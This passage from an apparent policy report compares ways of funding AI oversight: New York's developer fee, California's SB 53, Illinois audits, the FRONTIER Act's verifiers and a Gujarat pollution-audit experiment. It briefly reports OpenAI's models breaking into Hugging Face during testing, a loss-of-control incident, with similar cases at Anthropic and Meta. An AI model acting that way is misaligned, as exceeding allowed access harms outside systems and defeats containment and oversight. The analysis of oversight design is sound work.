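A is unlikely to leave New York just to avoid the fee. If it makes 6% of its sales there, leaving would save $6 million but lose $3.6 billion in revenue. Moving its engineers to New Jersey would not avoid the fee, because the act also covers models that a company deploys or operates in New York.

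The department would also have to decide which revenue counts. The $500 million threshold includes revenue from a developer's affiliates. If the fee used the same measure, a company that earns most of its money from advertising could pay for much of the supervision of specialist AI developers. The expert group that advised California's governor warned that company-wide thresholds may not separate a company's AI work from the rest of its business.

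### How SB 53 lost its audits

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill that required outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but amendments in September 2025 removed that requirement. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

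*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Even after the amendments, the state chamber of commerce and two technology associations called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a breach. Industry influence explains the loss of the audits better than free riding does, because a legislature worried only about cost could have made developers pay for them.

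The remaining requirements mostly concern disclosure. The California State Assembly's analysis notes that the bill sets no standards for what developers disclose. Developers must follow their own frameworks, but the law does not require anyone outside the company to check regularly that they do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing detailed technical standards into law, but it does not rule out audits, since an auditor could check a company against whatever framework it currently has.

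In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which gives advice on putting SB 53 into practice. It describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify their claims. So far, California relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they claim. The paper recommends that the state strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

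### An allegation and a subpoena

In February 2026, a nonprofit called the Midas Project made the first public allegation of a breach. It claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk.

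OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that kind of independence. Outsiders who read the framework still can't easily determine whether the model could work that way. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

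The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was much more serious, but the state said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law also did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Mission Local, which published Pho's article, adds that much of the research into the hacks came from outside auditors whom OpenAI had chosen to let in.

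The incidents fell outside the definition of a critical safety incident, so a larger budget would not have helped. New York and Illinois define the term in much the same way, but New York's office can require additional reporting by rule, so it may be able to cover such incidents without a new law.

OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI may have asked because it had already slowed some of its own work for safety reasons and a law would bind its competitors too. Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because developers might otherwise weaken their safety programmes to compete.

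California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta does not have to rely on SB 53. OpenAI made binding security commitments to him when it restructured in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

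By early December, California had announced no penalty under SB 53. According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", who could help his office test a company's claims.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois charges developers for the state's work and also makes them pay for an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers.

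The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. It can see unredacted documents, but the developer may make it read them on site and restrict note-taking. The auditor assesses whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

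Publishing the reports turns what could have been a club good into a public good, because officials in California and New York can read them for free, and so can the developer's customers. But redactions may hide the most useful parts, and the state normally receives a redacted version too.

In Illinois, each large developer pays a pro rata share of the estimated cost for the current year, plus a share of any deficit from earlier years. If the agency expects to spend $8 million but spends $10 million, it can add the $2 million to later bills. As in New York, the law does not specify the formula for calculating each share.

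Penalties go into a special state fund for money from consumer protection and corporate cases, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. If the attorney general can use that money for further cases, the office has a financial reason to enforce the law.

### States that benefit without paying

Developers generally release the same model throughout the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have therefore created a de facto national standard. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. People in the other 47 states can benefit from safer models without paying for any of the three agencies.

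As with inspections in the EU, a large state may gain enough from an office to pay for it alone when a smaller state would not. If a $10 million office prevents $100 million in harm that would have been spread evenly over the country's population, California would gain nearly $12 million. New York would gain about $6 million, which is less than the office costs.

Charging developers changes this calculation because the companies pass the cost on to customers and shareholders, most of whom live outside New York. The fee therefore collects money from people New York could not easily tax, which partly solves the problem of free riding among states.

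States other than these three have also taken action. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Pennsylvania joined a coalition of attorneys general seeking answers from the company, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports.

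But these states stepped in after others had discovered the problem. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to KQED. An elected attorney general also gets publicity from investigating a famous incident, but not from reading every developer's quarterly risk summaries. Free riding is therefore likely to be worse for routine monitoring than for investigating famous incidents.

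New York's office may share confidential incident reports with other government bodies but doesn't have to. It could use this discretion to encourage other states to contribute staff or information in return. However, withholding a report might leave those states' residents less safe, so it would be hard to do in a serious case.

### The threat of a federal override

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Trump administration wants a comprehensive federal law instead of separate state ones. Congress could override state laws, and one federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, includes its own audits and fees. PYMNTS reports that observers widely expect legal challenges arguing that federal law overrides the RAISE Act, though the act will take effect unless a court strikes it down.

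This uncertainty discourages states from building an office. Suppose a state spends $4 million on recruitment and a secure reporting system, then gains $2 million a year after running costs. If the office stays open for five years, the state comes out $6 million ahead. But if each year there is a 50% chance that Congress or a court closes the office before it delivers that year's benefit, the expected gain before subtracting the set-up cost is only about $1.9 million, less than half of that cost. If the yearly chance is 20%, the expected gain is about $5.4 million, so the office is still worth building.

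Fees from developers protect the state from some of this risk, but only if it collects them while the law is in force. They don't solve the hiring problem, since a specialist may not want to leave a secure job for an office that might close in a year. The threat also makes free riding harder to identify, because a state without an office may be relying on New York or waiting for Congress.

An existing state office could also influence what Congress does. OpenAI describes its strategy as "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws eventually become the national standard. New York's office can accept reports made under an equally strict federal rule, and Illinois can do the same if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits. A federal law with its own enforcement would spread the cost over the whole country, but one that only blocked state laws would leave nobody to enforce the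 rules.

### Taking money from the regulated

Supporters of industry funding can point out that under California's arrangement, a tax-funded AI unit has to compete with disaster relief for money, whereas New York's developers owe their share whether or not they like the regulator. It is also arguably fair for companies to pay for the supervision their products need.

The objection to fee funding is that a regulator may go easy on the companies that pay its salaries. When only a few companies pay, each can object strongly to the budget, and a dominant payer has even more influence. Companies can also challenge their fees in court, as Meta and TikTok did in Europe. If developers pay for everything, a department has less reason to keep its costs down.

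Tax funding does not make a regulator independent, though. Developers can also lobby over a tax-funded budget, and they compete with regulators for the same few experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The New York department that will house the AI office charges some of the businesses it regulates, yet PYMNTS reports that it has a record of aggressive cybersecurity examinations.

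Dependence on compulsory fees seems less dangerous than it sounds, because a developer cannot withhold payment or choose another regulator. The larger weakness may be that New York's office receives its money whether or not it does anything. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, regulators with guaranteed funding ended up shirking. The office must publish an annual report from 2028, but the report will include only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, so readers may struggle to tell whether the office is doing its job.

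Auditors in Illinois face a more direct conflict of interest. A developer is not allowed to tie an auditor's pay to the result, but it chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year.

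## The Gujarat experiment on paying auditors from a common pool

Illinois will make large AI developers hire independent auditors from 2028, but each developer may choose its own. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for half of the factories in two regions. Under the new arrangement, auditors reported much more truthfully and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

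### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The High Court then ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to measure the factory's pollution three times a year and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board regulated about 20,000 factories, by Duflo and colleagues' count. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reported in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board had too few staff to inspect all the polluting factories.

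A factory could replace an auditor that reported bad news. The rules only barred it from keeping the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to ban auditors that filed false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. People living downstream would have benefited from honest readings, but they did not hire or pay the auditors.

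### Four changes to the auditor's job

The experiment covered 473 factories, most of them in textiles, around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw placed 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
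- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

To work out the accuracy pay, the researchers scored each pollutant as

*Δ* = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely they vary. If *s* is 200 and an auditor reports 30 where the college finds 130, the score is −0.5. The researchers averaged these scores across water and air pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

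### What the repeat checks found

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. The approximate results for all pollutants, using the study's regression estimates, were:

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
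| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 10% | 9% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading passes without being low enough to look suspicious. Under the old system, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The new system reduced this to about 5 points.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come only from better auditors signing up.

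About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those factories had records of violations.

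The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from factories far above it. Those factories were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. When the board's inspectors found pollution between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when pollution was above ten times the limit.

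The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. These estimates depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and leave out some of the factories' costs.

### Which part did the work?

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment, pooled payment and repeat checks each contributed, because every factory under the new system got all three. Testing each part separately would have required many more factories.

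The bonuses for accuracy started a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution had been falling under the new system, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump under the old system. This suggests the bonuses made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time.

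The parts of the reform probably depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. Repeat checks would be less effective if factories chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

### Why doubling inspections changed little

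Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested whether the board should inspect more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the inspection rate at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The expected penalty helps explain this. Suppose losing power would cost a factory 2 million rupees. If the board cuts the power in one in 20 cases where a factory is slightly over the limit, an extra inspection adds 100,000 rupees to that factory's expected penalty, which may be less than the cost of cleaning up. For a factory at more than ten times the limit, which faces severe action in seven cases out of ten, an extra inspection adds 1.4 million rupees. But the board already inspected the factories it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year, while half of all factories received less than one visit a year. Random visits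 therefore went mostly to factories where they added little to the expected penalty.

In the team's simulations, inspections that the board targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Choosing auditors at random works well because it stops factories from picking lenient ones, but choosing which factories to inspect at random works badly because it ignores what inspectors already know. An AI regulator could likewise assign auditors at random but order the deepest audits for the developers it is most concerned about. But if it penalised only disasters, more audits would do little to reduce ordinary corner-cutting.

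### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012, but the High Court did not approve them until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and factories pay a fixed fee. J-PAL says the board expanded the tested reforms across the state, but 3ie found that the board had not introduced on-site repeat checks by 2019. Officials read the audit reports instead.

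No official explained why, though 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may be the reason. Repeat checks also have the fewest supporters of any part of the package, because polluting factories and careless auditors don't want them and the benefits are spread among everyone who relies on the reports. Money raised for the study funded the pool during the experiment, so the results don't show whether factories or taxpayers would have paid for the checks willingly.

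### Auditing AI developers

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside experts regularly audit the leading AI developers, with access to confidential information. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits and relies on donations rather than audit fees. Several co-authors work for organisations that could gain business from the proposal, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research.

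The proposal defines four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | What auditors can examine | What they can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the model itself, for weeks or a few months | Glaring problems, if the company is honest | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Internal records, some training logs and staff, for months | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | $1 million or more |
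| 3 | Any system or decision, over several years | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Everything continuously, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate, well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible at the time.

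They also recognise that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee does not depend on the result. They list several other ways to pay, including insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator. Because evidence is limited, they recommend none of these and instead call for urgent research and progress by the end of 2026. They do not require the money to come from someone other than the developer until level 3. The levels they recommend for now could therefore operate under the payment system that failed in Gujarat.

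### A pool for AI audits

A compulsory fee on large developers, like the fees in New York and Illinois, could fund the pool. Suppose five developers each need a $1 million audit every year, and a second team repeats a fifth of the work at the same rate. The pool would need $6 million a year. The state could split this among the developers in proportion to their revenue, so no developer could lower its bill by finding a cheaper or friendlier auditor. A public body could then choose the auditors by lot, after excluding any with a conflict of interest.

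For a repeat check, a second team would test the same frozen version of the model with the same access, without seeing the first team's results. It would also have to confirm that the company had released this version. The teams' results could differ even if both worked properly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and the teams may choose different questions. If each team set the model 200 different tasks, chance could easily explain a gap between 30% and 36% solved, but a gap between 30% and 50% would need another explanation.

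### Few auditors, few developers and no meter

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, with more capacity than the new system could use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. The organisations they work for also specialise, for example in deception or biological risks, so a simple lottery could assign the wrong experts. The public body could hold a separate draw for each speciality, but if only two organisations were qualified, a developer could cultivate good relations with both. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. In Gujarat, colleges that never audited the factories in the experiment repeated the readings, and universities or government institutes could play a similar role in AI.

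Because there are so few developers, auditors may also hope for jobs at the companies they examine. Pooled payment doesn't remove that incentive, so Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. A new auditor also needs time to learn how a company's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work. With only five developers, a regulator could check part of every audit instead of one audit in five. It could not learn much from a randomised trial, though, because five companies are too few to compare.

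The most serious difference is probably that AI auditing has no agreed method of measurement. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants with the same technology and procedures. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for this. Paying auditors for accuracy could even backfire. If an auditor discovered a dangerous capability through unusually clever questions and the team rechecking the work missed it, the better auditor would look inaccurate and earn less.

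A regulator could tie auditors' pay to accuracy only on facts that a second team can reliably confirm, such as whether a company ran the tests it described. Random assignment and pooled payment don't depend on such confirmation, so they should be easier to apply to AI. But without repeat checks, an auditor could take the money and do little work.

### The American fee for checking auditors

American financial regulation offers a way to pay for those checks. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board sets standards for the auditors of public companies, inspects samples of their work and can penalise them. It gets most of its money from a compulsory fee, which the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve each year. Brokers and dealers pay part of the fee. Public companies, except some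 small ones, pay the rest roughly in proportion to their market value, and their share does not depend on what the inspectors find. For AI developers without publicly traded shares, the fee would have to be based on something else, such as revenue.

Public companies in the United States still choose and pay their own auditors, although a collectively funded board checks the auditors' work. Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees but not the repeat checks. Brundage and colleagues want a board like the American one for AI auditors, with diverse sources of funding. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would let developers choose their verifiers. The board's inspectors could still repeat parts of audits under such a system, but verifiers would know that developers decide whether to rehire them.

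## The FRONTIER Act and licensed verifiers paid by developers

In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators to check for them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for business. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply a version of this idea to the largest AI developers.

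AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes this way of paying for checks but sets out the main case for it. Legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and rules they fix in advance can't keep up with the technology. Private regulators are closer to the technology, and competition might push them to improve their tests. A regulatory market also makes developers pay for checks that benefit everyone, as New York's fee will, but unlike the fee, it lets developers choose who receives their money.

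American bills call the private regulator an independent verification organisation (IVO), or verifier for short.

### Where the bill stands

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader draft they had released in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft would have made every large developer hire a licensed verifier and would have overridden some state laws for three years. The bill requires only the very largest developers to hire one, and its override of state laws has no end date.

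The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. None of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

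### Two sizes of developer

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two size thresholds, both measured over the previous three years:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Total spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Yearly audit and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
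| What the check covers | Whether the developer follows its own frontier AI framework | Whether its framework and safeguards are good enough |

A developer needs an auditor and a verifier only if it passes both the revenue and the spending threshold. A company that spent $12 billion on training but had not yet sold anything would need neither, however dangerous its model, though it would still have to report serious incidents. The Department of Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if training became much cheaper, a company could build an equally powerful model and stay below them. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), cosponsor Scott Franklin defended the spending threshold as a way to spare start-ups unnecessary red tape.

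The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois, and the auditor needs no licence.

A verifier has the much harder task of judging whether a developer reduces catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is below 5%, so a verifier that puts the chance at 2% would approve it and one that puts it at 8% would not. Current tests can't settle such a disagreement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A developer could therefore find a verifier that sincerely holds a more optimistic view.

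### From a report to a penalty

The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so a developer can't withhold a bad report, as some New York employers did with their bias audits. However, the bill doesn't stop a verifier from discussing a draft with the developer first.

The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to give its opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. If new information overturns an earlier finding that the risk was acceptable, the verifier must file an extra report within seven days. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of each regular report.

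A verifier may refer violations to the US attorney general and to any state attorneys general who have opted in. It doesn't have to, and it may lose a client it reports. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, however, it must refer the risk to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A 20-day violation could therefore cost a developer as much as 20 separate violations in California.

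Under the bill, a very large developer can be fined for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or not responding to its report, but not for having safeguards that the verifier considers inadequate. A developer could propose weak fixes, receive a negative opinion, pass it on to Commerce as required and carry on. Commerce might be able to close this gap, because its regulations must specify when corrective action is mandatory.

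The secretary of commerce could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. But the secretary would have to find that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and a verifier might well consider a developer's safeguards poor without thinking a disaster was about to happen.

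The bill improves on California's law in one respect. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours.

### Which costs stay with taxpayers

Developers would pay for most of the checking, but taxpayers would pay for nearly all of the government's work:

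| Task | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | An auditor the developer chooses | Developer |
| Continuing assessment | A licensed verifier the developer chooses | Developer |
| Registering large developers | Commerce | Large developers, through a fee |
| Licensing and overseeing verifiers | Commerce | Federal taxpayers |
| Reviewing reports on incidents and risks | Commerce | Federal taxpayers |
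| Emergency orders | Secretary of commerce | Federal taxpayers |
| Lawsuits | US and state attorneys general | Federal and state taxpayers |
| Yearly study of the market for verifiers | Government Accountability Office | Federal taxpayers |

The fee may cover only the cost of administering registration. Suppose Commerce spends $20 million a year on its duties under the act, including $500,000 on registration. If ten large developers split the fee equally, each would pay $50,000 and taxpayers would pay the other $19.5 million. Under a charge like New York's, which covers the cost of administering the whole act, each developer would pay $2 million.

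The bill does not fund the remaining $19.5 million, so Congress would have to provide it every year. Congress could pass the act and then underfund the office that licenses verifiers, as Stigler warned can happen to any law. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. If it displaced the New York and Illinois laws, a taxpayer-funded federal office would take over work that developers pay for in those states.

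State attorneys general could still enforce the federal act. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to pause, so a state could spend a year building a case and then lose control of it.

The payment rules are also stricter for auditors than for verifiers, which have more discretion and influence. A developer may not make an auditor's pay depend on the result of the yearly audit, but the bill has no such ban for verifiers. It leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to regulations that Commerce would have 180 days to write.

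### Three ways to pay a private regulator

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used a mathematical model to examine how a government should pay private regulators. Each regulator chooses to be thorough or cheap. A thorough regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies but earns 1 unit less than a cheap one, which catches none. The government can pay regulators an extra 1.2 units for each company they oversee.

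If every regulator receives this payment, a thorough one ends up with 0.2 and a lax one with 1.2. The gap is still 1, so the payment gives no regulator a reason to be thorough.

In the model, regulators don't stay thorough if the government pays them a bounty only when they catch an unsafe company. Companies can see how thorough their regulator is before they decide whether to be safe. Many behave well under a thorough regulator, which then has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. It loses money and becomes less thorough, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

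What works better is to pay every regulator but take the payment back if the government discovers that it missed an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call this a vigilant incentive. The regulator now earns money for keeping companies safe, even when there is nothing to catch. These are the regulators' earnings under each system:

| Payment | Companies unsafe under any regulator: thorough / cheap | Companies safe only under a thorough regulator: thorough / cheap |
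|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.20 / 1.20 | 0.20 / 1.20 |
| Bounty | −0.28 / 0 | −1.00 / 0 |
| Vigilant | −0.57 / 0 | 0.20 / 0 |

Only a vigilant incentive makes thoroughness pay, and only if companies respond to it. The payment *g* has to satisfy

*g* > *d* / (1 − *q*²)

where *d* is the extra cost of being thorough and *q* is the chance that a cheap regulator catches an unsafe company. The chance is squared because the regulator has to catch two unsafe rivals to keep its payment. When *d* is 1 and *q* is zero, any payment above 1 is enough. If cheap regulators caught half of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, because they would sometimes keep it too.

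In the simulations, vigilant incentives made many but not all regulators thorough. When companies got used to being safe, some regulators became complacent and unsafe behaviour returned.

The model has 50 companies and 50 regulators, far more than the real market would have, and each copies peers that earn more. The model also assumes that the government can find out which unsafe companies a regulator missed, which would require capable government inspectors. Finally, it matches companies with regulators, so a company can't leave a strict one for a lenient one. The results therefore show that a payment system can fail even when companies can't choose their regulators. Bova and colleagues expect that real companies would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favourably.

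### What a verifier could lose

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would not pay verifiers, so it would penalise them by revoking their licences rather than by taking back payment. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had ignored it. This would work much like a vigilant incentive, because a verifier that stayed silent about a problem would risk losing its licence.

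The threat is strong enough only if Commerce would discover bad assessments often enough. Suppose a licence is worth $30 million in future profits and thorough work costs a verifier an extra $2 million a year. Being strict also carries a one-in-five chance of losing a client worth $10 million, an expected loss of another $2 million. The verifier then gains from being strict only if leniency would raise its yearly chance of losing the licence by more than 13 percentage points. If a public body assigned verifiers, as in Gujarat, the client couldn't leave and this threshold would fall to about 7 percentage points.

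The bill makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except when their wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. Someone who lost only property could not sue the verifier, even for wilful misconduct. The bill also bans verifiers from knowingly misleading anyone in their reports, but sets no fine for doing so.

Immunity weakens a verifier's financial incentive to be careful, but by less than it might seem, because a verifier can't pay more than it owns. If careless work raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points, paying for the full damage would cost $2 million on average. A verifier that owns only $50 million would lose an average of $100,000. Without immunity, a small organisation might also refuse to assess the most dangerous models. AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance,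 which would put insurers' own money at risk.

### The lesson from credit ratings

Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. An agency that gave low ratings could lose the next deal to a more generous competitor. Many securities with top ratings later lost much of their value. Bova and colleagues, citing Clark and Hadfield, warn that private AI regulators could miss new risks as the rating agencies did.

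Official recognition didn't prevent this. American regulators had relied on recognised agencies since the 1970s, and a 2006 law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating the agencies' methods. The FRONTIER Act is stricter. Commerce would have to approve a verifier's tests before licensing it, and revoke the licence if new technology made those tests obsolete. It could also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

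These safeguards are worth having, but Commerce would get much less feedback on verifiers than investors eventually got on credit ratings. Bad ratings became obvious when many borrowers stopped paying. If a lenient verifier approves a model with a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster, there is a 98% chance that the model causes no disaster that year and the verifier looks as good as a strict one. Commerce would usually have to repeat the verifier's work to find the mistake.

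A supporter could reply that the alternative may be no outside check at all. California still relies mostly on developers' own assessments, and even Anthropic has written that "self-assessment is not enough", according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom also compared verification to an independent crash test. Crash testers can measure the damage to a car, but AI verifiers would often have to rely on judgement. A check that developers pay for can also be worse than none if people trust it too much, and Gujarat's old audits greatly overstated compliance.

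### Too few verifiers to lose one

The threat of losing a licence is only credible if other verifiers can take over the work. Suppose three verifiers share five very large developers, and Commerce revokes the licence of a verifier with two clients. The other verifiers may not have enough qualified staff to take them on, and neither client will want a verifier that gets most of its income from that client's main competitor. Commerce would be under pressure to give the original verifier another chance.

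Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many existing assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The bill lets verifiers hire specialists as subcontractors, which would help them cover subjects from biology to cybersecurity. But if every verifier hired the same few specialists, they would compete less than the number of licences suggests.

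The shortage could also delay the whole system. Developers would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take a client, so the requirement would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and Commerce issued the first licence that December, developers would have until December 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029.

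### Which checks should stay public

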